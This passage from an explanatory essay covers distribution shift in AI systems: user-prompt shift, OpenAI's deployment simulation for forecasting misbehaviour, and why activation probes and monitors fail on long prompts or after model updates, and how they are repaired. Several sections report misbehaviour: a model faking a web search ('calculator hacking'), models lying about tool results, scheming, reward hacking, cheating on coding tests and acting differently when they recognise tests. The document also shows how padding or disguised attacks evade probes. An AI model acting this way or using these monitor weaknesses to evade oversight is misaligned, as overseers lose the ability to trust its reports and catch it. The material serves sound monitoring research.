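If AI systems behave like the decoders, varied training data should protect them against shifts within the range it covers, but may not protect them against shifts outside it. A chatbot trained on many languages and document types should cope when its users move from one to another, but it has no such protection when they bring a new kind of task or ask about a fact that has changed since training. Varied data can help with concept shift only if the input shows which answer applies. Electrode B did this for the cursor, and a date in the prompt might do it for a question about Messi's team. Similarly, a probe trained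 on activations from several versions of a model may still work after another update of the same kind, but a developer would need to test it after a new kind of update.

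## What happens to a language model when its inputs change?

A broadly trained chatbot seems fairly robust to a few months of change in its users' prompts, at least in how often it misbehaves. Small models tuned on one group of users do much worse on another group, and probes trained on short prompts can miss nearly all attacks in long prompts.

### Tuning on the wrong users

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share their chats in return for free access. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum used only the first prompt and reply from each of 479,000 of its English conversations to test how well a model tuned on some users' prompts serves other users.

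They divided the prompts in three ways. For time, they cut the collection into 12 equal blocks in date order. For user groups, they used IP addresses to tell people apart and sorted them by how early each person had joined and how many prompts each sent per day. For place, they used nine cities and regions, such as Tokyo, Paris and California. Pairing each training set with different test sets gave 192 settings.

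The researchers fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They compared each one with a model built from the same base but tuned on prompts from the target group or period. In each setting, both models answered 100 new prompts from that group or period, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose the better reply or declared a tie.

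| What differs between training and test | Similarity of the prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity score, called MAUVE, is close to 1 when two collections of text look alike. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

The paper's main result is that the shifted model lost an average of 73% of its head-to-head comparisons. This doesn't mean that its accuracy fell by 73%. If both models answered every question correctly but the rival always laid out its answers a little better, the shifted model could lose every comparison with no fall in accuracy.

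Even without any shift, the loss rate wouldn't be zero, because two equally good models would each win half of the comparisons that weren't ties. By that standard, the effect of time was small, with the shifted model winning 37% of comparisons and losing 44%. This is partly because the two models' training data overlapped. For the sixth block, for example, the rival trained on all six blocks so far, while the shifted model might have trained on the first three. In the other two splits, the rival trained only on the target group or place.

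This difference in design may explain why the similarity score predicts losses poorly across different kinds of split. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average for splits by time, but the model tuned on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts.

Even so, 87% to 2% is surprisingly lopsided for two models that learned from replies by the same family of chatbots. Near-identical prompts might explain some of the gap. High-volume users often sent variations of a single template, and the training and test prompts came from the same group, so the model tuned on the target group may have trained on prompts almost identical to those in the test. Better replies in one group's data can't explain the gap, because every group served as both source and target, and the model tuned on the target won in both directions. Unfamiliar wording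 probably wasn't the main problem, since the tuned models predicted the text of other groups' prompts about as well as that of randomly sampled prompts.

These results are weak evidence about the largest models. Across user groups, the 14-billion-parameter model lost slightly more often than the 7-billion one from the same family (89% and 88%), so doubling the size didn't help, but frontier models are probably many times larger than either. Each of these models also learned from at most 10,000 conversations, usually from a single group or place, while developers tune general chatbots on many kinds of request at once. Varied training data was the main protection for decoders and image classifiers, but Seegmiller and Preum didn't test deliberately mixed training sets. Their results apply most directly to a company that tunes a small model on its existing customers and then offers it to new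 ones.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has studied the problem from the other side, by keeping the model fixed and changing the conversations it answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
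2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers tried this on releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they improved the simulation after the model's release.

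According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

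Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, coming closer for 8 of those 11. The search for new misbehaviour would also have found the one new kind that appeared during this period, though the researchers established this only in hindsight.

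### Shifted prompts or an unfaithful test?

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after its release. Let $r(5.4\to 5.2)$ be the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and let $r(5.4)$ be its rate in real use. Then

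$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{shifted prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{test environment}}$$

The prompt factor compares the same model in the same software on two sets of conversations. The environment factor compares the simulation with real use on the same model's traffic.

With a perfect test environment, the largest forecasting error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The largest actual error was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. If shifted prompts contributed a factor of at most 2.5 to this error, the test environment contributed a factor of at least 8.

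The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software used in production. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because web pages and files change after the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

They therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, and tested this on coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The imitator had access to the original tool results, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of online services. For each task, they gave a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and had it pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to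 the 50% expected from guessing.

The limit of 2.5 comes from a single release. The old conversations were from December 2025 and January 2026, and the new ones were from March 2026, only about two to three months later. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so the user never reacts to it, just as T5 couldn't react to a decoder tested on his stored recordings. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

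Misbehaviour rates also varied while the same model was in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. The change of model mattered more only for the kinds that varied most. Changes in users' prompts may not be the whole cause, because OpenAI also changed the instructions it places before each conversation. Still, the researchers suggest sampling only the most recent traffic, since last month's conversations may resemble next month's more than an average over the whole deployment does.

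### How old can the conversations be?

WildChat is a harder test because its conversations are two to three years older than the traffic OpenAI wanted to predict. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent traffic, which is a modest loss for such old data.

Forecast accuracy differs greatly between kinds of misbehaviour, which the average doesn't show. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at five models and found that 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, such as lying about a tool's results, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and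 3% were just a single greeting. Such short conversations seldom give a model the chance to misreport its work on a long task.

So the age of the data seems to matter less than which kinds of task it covers. Many short chats today still resemble short chats from 2023, but hardly any of those older chats resemble a long coding task with a dozen tools. This fits the earlier point that, for language models, the useful overlap in support is between kinds of task.

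Both studies used WildChat, but their results need not conflict, because they used it differently. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on the old conversations and found that models tuned on the wrong part of the dataset usually do worse. OpenAI used the conversations only to test large models that had already learned from far more data, and found that the full dataset still predicts the behaviour of much newer models.

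### Tests are shifted inputs too

Prompts written for safety tests also differ from what users type, and models can often distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for mentions of alignment tests and, more broadly, of oversight or grading of its work.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
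|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

(Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer didn't intend, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.)

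The "classified as a test" column is a rough measure of distance between distributions, similar to the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The rate at which GPT-5.2 classifies inputs as tests differs by about 94 percentage points between these tests and real use, but by only 0.3 points between simulated and real use. Another classifier might separate simulated from real use better, so 0.3 points is a lower limit on the distance between them.

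The distance matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The monitors also judged that reasoning about being tested influenced the model's decisions more in the tests for scheming and reward hacking than in simulated deployments. A low misbehaviour rate on these tests could therefore understate misbehaviour in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

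### From short prompts to a million tokens

Changes in prompts also affect the monitors that read a model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed the same, so any failure came from the inputs or the probe. The attacks in the training data were mostly single prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. To test long prompts, the researchers surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

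The model computes one activation vector for every token, so a probe has to combine many scores into one, which is called pooling. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. In simplified form, the main choices are

$$\text{mean: } \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad \text{attention: } \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}} \qquad \text{max: } \max_j s_j$$

where $a_j$ is a second learned number that determines how much the token counts.

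Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that score 5, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the mean score is above 0. In a prompt with 100 other tokens, the mean is 2 and the probe raises the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the code lowers the mean to −0.999 and the probe misses the attack.

Attention reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it. If each harmful token counts 400 times as much as an ordinary one, the harmful tokens have almost all the weight in the short prompt but only about 4% in the long one, where the score is −0.74.

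Taking the maximum avoids dilution, since the score is 5 at any prompt length. But a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores above 0, independently of the others, a 200-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time.

The real probes failed in these ways:

| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
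|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Max | 15% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Trained with attention, used with max | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| Attention within short windows, then max | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Best design from an automated search | 10% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The windowed probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, computes a weighted average of the token scores in each run of 10 tokens and outputs the highest average. With equal weights, a stray token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.4, which does not trigger an alarm. A harmful request of 100 tokens that each score 5 fills whole windows, so the probe still outputs 5.

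A lower threshold can fix a probe after a simple offset, but it probably would not have fixed the mean probe. In the invented example, a harmless long prompt scores −1 and a harmful one −0.999. A threshold between them would work only if ordinary differences in score between one body of code and another were smaller than 0.001, which is unlikely.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The windowed probe came close to the same accuracy after training on short prompts alone. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well, tried about 2,500 designs. The best one also came close after training only on short prompts, though long prompts helped it indirectly because the search used some to score its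 candidates.

Neither the new designs nor training on long prompts solved the other shifts. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% and 36%, respectively. Only 41 of the roughly 3,000 training examples were multi-turn attacks. As with the decoders, varied training data helped with the kinds of variation it included, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad robustness needs both varied data and a suitable design.

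The researchers reduced errors further by using the probe's result in clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to look for attacks. By their weighted measure, this combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash check every prompt. Language models can also miss attacks in long prompts. Flash missed 6% of them, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%.

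Even tiny changes to a prompt can affect a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo strongly rotates the activations at the changed token, but that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. Probes often read only the last token, so a typo near the end could matter most. One remedy is to add fixed text after the user's message, in a separate copy of the computation that the user never sees, and to read the activations at that text. The typo's effect is weaker there, while the signal that the probe needs survives.

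Other probes have held up better. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a frozen probe that detects when a model mixes up which details in its prompt belong together. The probe remained more useful than the model's confidence on all six models tested, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. When they combined two of these changes, the probe remained more useful on five of the six. These results only compare the probe with the model's confidence, so both could have become less accurate.

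### Which of these are covariate shift?

The prompt factor in OpenAI's simulation is the clearest case. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that GPT-5.4's reply to conversation $x$ counts as a certain kind of misbehaviour. If $P$ is the distribution of the old conversations and $Q$ that of the new ones, the two simulated rates are

$$r(5.4\to5.2)=\sum_x P(x)\,m(x), \qquad r(5.4\to5.4)=\sum_x Q(x)\,m(x)$$

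The model, software and grader are the same in both, so $m(x)$ can't change. Only the frequencies of the conversations can change, so any shift is covariate shift by construction. In neural recordings, the equivalent of $m(x)$ may change too.

The environment factor is different because it can change things other than $x$. Different software can change $m(x)$ itself, which amounts to testing a slightly different decoder. A tool that returns different results changes part of the model's input outside the user's conversation. This would also be covariate shift if $x$ included those results.

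Whether the Gemini probes face covariate shift or concept shift depends on where one measures the input. A request for help with an attack is still harmful when a million tokens of code surround it, so the correct label for the whole prompt hasn't changed. But the correct label for a given score after averaging has changed. In the invented example, a score near −1 always meant "harmless" in training but can now also come from an attack. The probe's own pooling causes this concept shift.

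Importance weighting couldn't have fixed this, because the training data contained no prompts of nearly a million tokens to weight more heavily. The better designs worked because they built in a rule that relates long prompts to short ones: a harmful request stays harmful when harmless code is added to it.

Seegmiller and Preum also describe the changes in WildChat as covariate shift. That is plausible for most of the changes, since later prompts tended to be longer and to include the format the user wanted. But their experiment couldn't have detected a change in what people want from the same prompt, because GPT-4o scored all the replies by one fixed standard. OpenAI's graders were also fixed. If users now want something different when they type "fix this bug", a fixed grader will still give the old kind of reply the same score.

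## What happens to a monitor when the model it reads is updated?

Fine-tuning a language model often makes a frozen probe stale, while compressing the model hardly affects it. In most cases studied, the information the probe needs is still in the activations, so a developer can repair the probe by running the same prompts through the old and new models. The Gemini probes failed because the prompts changed while the model stayed the same. An update changes the model instead, so it is closer to what happened to T5's cursor decoder.

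### Twelve updates to two models

Duan trained four kinds of probe on two small open chatbots, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and ran the probes unchanged on updated versions of the chatbots. One kind detected harmful requests, another personal data, and a third high-stakes situations. The fourth used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person.

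Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores numbers such as the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. The other seven fine-tuned the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a small addition:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, with Duan's settings $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096. Training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Duan trained such adapters for following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal data. In three conditions, Duan merged $BA$ permanently into $W$, and in one, QLoRA, Duan trained the adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

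With six layers and five training runs per probe, this gave 2,520 "cells", each a combination of model, probe, update, layer and run.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Cells where AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Cells where AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

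Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the cause is the change in the weights and not the software that applies it. The type of probe mattered as much as the type of update:

| Probe | AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms | Cells where AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
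| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| XSTest | 0.99 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

These figures include the quantised models, which account for 16 of the 768 large drops. On the fine-tuned models alone, the personal-data probes therefore had a large drop in at least 82% of cells, and the XSTest probes in at most 12%. AUC also understates the damage. The high-stakes probes' AUC barely fell, but at a 1% false-alarm rate they caught 12 percentage points fewer of their target prompts.

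Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells to find out whether the updates had destroyed the information or only moved it. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still there, as it was in T5's recordings.

Duan also tried to predict staleness before testing the updated model. Predictors such as random forests estimated each cell's change in AUC from the kind of probe and update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how well the old activations separated the two classes. Duan compared them with simple tables of averages for similar cells. When Duan left a whole family of updates out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table. When Duan left out a model instead, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64), but there were only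 two models to learn from.

A developer with hundreds of monitors could use such predictions to decide which to check first. With only a few monitors, a developer can simply rerun some labelled test prompts, which takes little computing and measures the loss directly.

### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The study used four base models (models before any chat training) with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

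Tsatsos used XSTest to train a probe on each base model, then applied it unchanged to the model's distilled and instruction-tuned successors. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts. Yet the "safety direction", which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, turned by 30–35° under distillation and 17–34° under instruction tuning. Directions based on unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts under distillation.

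How can a probe survive a turn of 35°? Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are $d'$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes form two round clouds and the safety direction turns by an angle $\theta$, the old probe keeps a separation of $d'\cos\theta$. In the distilled version of Llama 3.1, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.09. The turn of 35° should leave the old probe with 1.71, or an AUC of 0.886. Tsatsos measured 0.897. A turn of 71°, the median angle between T5's decoders after one to two weeks, would have left 0.68.

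The old probes did slightly better than the formula predicts in all four distilled models, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. The distilled models also separated safe from unsafe prompts better than the base models did, which hid some of the loss from using an old probe. The old probes scored between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than newly trained ones.

A fixed alarm threshold can also produce more false alarms after an update, even if the AUC is stable. The same probes, at the same threshold, flagged 29–42% of benign requests that sound harmful on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models.

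### Why do some probes go stale and others survive?

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained probes only on XSTest, and XSTest probes were also the most stable in Duan's experiments. What the probe detects probably matters more than the amount of fine-tuning, which doesn't explain the difference because distillation on 800,000 examples did less harm than many of Duan's small adapters. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow feature that fine-tuning easily displaces, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions directly trained the models to rewrite text containing such data.

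A controlled experiment supports the idea that training a model on a property makes a probe for it stale. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with LoRA adapters on 20,000 ordinary conversations. For some versions, the training data also included about 2,000 questions asking whether a German news text was written by a human or an AI. Laubrock used other newspaper texts to test how well probes for AI authorship carried over between the base model and each fine-tuned one. The table gives the loss in $d'$ for probes that read the last token of the prompt in the upper third of the network.

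| Added to the ordinary conversations | Loss in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 |
| Authorship questions with random answers | 0.86 |
| Authorship questions with correct answers | 2.09 |

If a probe starts with a $d'$ of 3 (an AUC of 0.98), losing 2.09 would lower its AUC to 0.74. But probes that averaged the activations over the text itself lost at most 0.02 in all three versions. These probes were close to their maximum score, which could hide some loss.

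Laubrock found a similar pattern in six released base models and their post-trained versions. Over the tokens of the text, probes lost an average of 0.15 or less at every depth. At the last token, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers. The model forms its answer at the last token, so fine-tuning is most likely to change the activations there.

Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of raw text without chat formatting. This may partly explain why their results differ. Duan's probes lost more AUC when tested on the model's reply than on the prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030). But Duan's XSTest probes still worked at the last token after the update, so token position can't explain the whole difference.

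The choice of layer may contribute too. Duan tested six fixed layers and found that the failures were concentrated in particular combinations of probe and layer, while Tsatsos used the layers that worked best in the base model. Separating these causes would require varying the task, layer, position and update on the same models.

A model's behavior can change in an update even if a probe still works. Laubrock also asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In the base version of one model, Apertus, a probe separated true from false perfectly, but the model's answers ranked the statements the wrong way round. Fine-tuning corrected the answers while the probe's accuracy stayed perfect, so the update had changed how the model used the information.

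### When training continues

Monitors degraded most in models that were still being trained. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. These were apparently tiny models, trained from scratch on artificial stories, with 256 numbers in each activation vector. Finished models may change much less. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined, activations barely differed from those of the base models. Their cosine similarity on the same prompt was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation.

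Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked which neurons responded to 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", throughout the pretraining of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each element. For the 16 elements where grammar dictates a later token, the model's loss on those tokens levelled off within the first 4% of training. But the set of neurons was still changing after 2 trillion tokens. About 14% of the neurons identified at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end.

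Wilam compares this with drift in brains, where behaviour can also stay the same while the neurons behind it change. The information stayed readable too, as linear probes identified the Python elements at three checkpoints with a median accuracy above 99%. More than half of the neurons that left a set later came back, but no set returned as a whole. T5's tuning, by contrast, moved back towards its state on day 0. Wilam didn't test frozen probes, but one that relied on particular neurons would have become outdated even though the model's performance was stable.

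### Repairing a probe without labels

To repair stale probes, Duan and Dingeto fitted maps from the new activations to the old ones. For an affine map (a matrix plus a constant), this works as follows:

1. Collect prompts, which don't need labels, and run each one through both the old and the new model.
2. Record the two activation vectors at the same layer and token. Call them $a_i$ for the old model and $a'_i$ for the new one.
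3. Find the matrix $M$ and vector $m$ that best turn the new vectors into the old ones:

$$\min_{M,m}\ \sum_i \lVert a_i - (M a'_i + m)\rVert^2$$

4. In use, run each prompt through the new model only, apply the map, and give the result to the old probe.

The last step gives the score

$$w\cdot(Ma'+m)+c = (M^\top w)\cdot a' + (w\cdot m + c)$$

so the developer can fold the map into the probe's weights and constant, and the repaired probe costs no more to run than the old one.

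Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, and tested the maps in 216 cases. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired it in the other 111. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or exceeded 0.70, but the typical repair was much better. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC, and the map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that each new vector was matched with the wrong old one, the map made the probes worse.

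Dingeto's probes also recovered fully, with an affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs. This worked in all nine cases, including six in which the probe came from a separately trained model. Dingeto tried more restricted maps on one stale probe and two probes from separately trained models. A rotation alone, which is all that Procrustes matching can find, recovered about half the loss. Nearly full recovery required changes in 16 to 64 dimensions that also stretched or skewed the activations.

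The repair is a form of self-training. With ordinary least squares, the repaired probe is the same one that the developer would get by predicting the old scores directly from the new activations:

$$\min_{u,b}\ \sum_i \big(s_i - (u\cdot a'_i + b)\big)^2, \qquad s_i = w\cdot a_i + c$$

The scores $s_i$ serve as pseudo-labels. Unlike a cursor decoder's output on new recordings, they come from activations that the drift hasn't affected, so the new weights can correct the error.

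### Using distances instead of coordinates

Another approach is to build the probe on quantities that an update changes less. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes "anchored" probes, which don't read the activation vector itself. They read its angles to the activations of 300 or 600 fixed example prompts, called anchors:

$$r_j(x) = \arccos\frac{a(x)\cdot a(z_j)}{\lVert a(x)\rVert\,\lVert a(z_j)\rVert}$$

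Here $z_j$ is the $j$th anchor. Suppose a prompt's activation is $(3, 4)$ and two anchors are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The prompt's angles to the anchors are 53° and 37°. If an update rotates all activations by 90°, the prompt moves to $(-4, 3)$ and the anchors to $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, but the angles are still 53° and 37°. A probe that reads the angles would give the same output as before the update, while one that reads the raw coordinates would fail.

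The angles also allow a probe to be moved between models whose activation vectors have different lengths. The main version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and the anchors need no labels. The table shows AUCs for probes moved between models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The result for each new model uses the source probe that had worked best on the other models.

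| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies (BeaverTails prompts) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies (Toxic-chat prompts) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The true answer to a two-choice question (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Ordinary probes moved directly between two unrelated models with vectors of the same length generally did much worse, and on the trivia questions they did no better than chance. Anchored probes sometimes failed too. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the moved probe for maths solutions scored 0.52, while one trained on that model scored 0.79, so the information was present but arranged differently.

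The same paper repeated Duan's staleness test on XSTest, fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on refusals. Multi-layer anchored probes held up better than ordinary probes, losing 0.03 to 0.04 AUC on the 3-billion-parameter model and about 0.01 or less on the 7-billion-parameter one. Single-layer anchored probes lost 0.04 to 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.07 to 0.13 on the larger, so even XSTest probes can go stale.

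In these tests, the anchors kept their activations from the old model. Recomputing those activations in the new model should cancel any pure rotation. Doing so roughly halved the losses of the single-layer probes on the larger model, similar to what Dingeto found for rotation. It didn't reliably help on the smaller model, and it often made the multi-layer probes slightly worse.

### What a developer can replay

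Paired repair requires activation vectors from the old and new models for exactly the same input. A developer can get these by running last month's prompt through both last month's model and today's. No brain–computer interface offers such pairs. T5 can imagine the same movement again, but he may imagine it differently, and his brain can't be returned to last month's state. Researchers can therefore match only whole distributions of recordings, or averages of recordings from similar movements.

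Paired recordings of the same thought on both days would have shown which electrode changed in the earlier example, where one of two reversed its preference overnight. If the thought had made both electrodes fire fast yesterday, but today made the first fire slowly and the second fire fast, then the first had clearly changed.

Replay also makes it easier to reset an alarm threshold. Because both models process the same mix of prompts, the developer can choose a new threshold at which the probe flags the same share of prompts as before.

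Replay is even simpler if the developer keeps the labelled prompts that trained the original probe. A harmful request is still harmful after the model changes, so the developer can run the old prompts through the new model and train a new probe with the old labels. Duan's probes needed at most 1,000 prompts each. By contrast, getting new labels from T5 requires another session with targets on a screen. Because developers can retrain this way, the label-free map is most useful to someone who has the probe but not its training data, such as an outside auditor.

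The map requires the old model or its stored activations. Storing 7,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes only about 57 megabytes per layer, but the developer has to save them before deleting the old model.

### When pairing fails

A map may not work on inputs unlike those used to fit it, so one fitted on short English questions may fail on a long coding session. A map can also work for most properties but fail for some. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most data sets but not for code and language, where retraining them on the new model restored their accuracy.

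Sometimes the update removes the information that the monitor reads. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, with an extra loss that kept chosen words easy to read from its activations. When training continued without this loss, the AUC of even newly trained probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to about 0.84 within 250 steps. No linear map could have restored the old accuracy, because linear probes could no longer read the words as accurately from the new activations.

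Pairing is least useful for behaviour that only the new model shows. Suppose the new model has learned to cheat on coding tests and the old one never did. On a prompt where the new model is about to cheat, the old model's activations contain no plan to cheat, so the old probe gives a low score. That score becomes the pseudo-label for the new model's activations, so the fitted map treats the sign of cheating as harmless. Adding more such pairs reinforces the mistake.

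Duan's repairs don't test monitors of the model's own behaviour, because all four probes read properties of the prompt, which are the same for both models. Even the XSTest labels describe the request, not whether the model refused it. Labels that describe what the old model did can't be reused, since the new model may answer a request that the old one refused. Replaying old transcripts through the new model doesn't solve this, because the new model might have written different replies. To monitor the new model's behaviour, the developer needs new examples from that model, with new labels.

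## What if the system changes the data it will see next?

Most of the theory so far assumes that the target distribution doesn't depend on which model the developer deploys, but it often does. An agent's actions determine what situations it meets next, users change their requests in response to a chatbot's answers, and their reactions may become training data for its successor. The inputs are then neither independent of each other nor drawn from a fixed distribution.

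### How one mistake leads to another

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied learners that copy an expert. Suppose a steering model is trained on recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A small mistake takes the car closer to the edge, where the model has little training data and is more likely to make another mistake. The model has caused its own covariate shift. The right way to steer from each position is unchanged, but the car now reaches positions that were rare in the training data.

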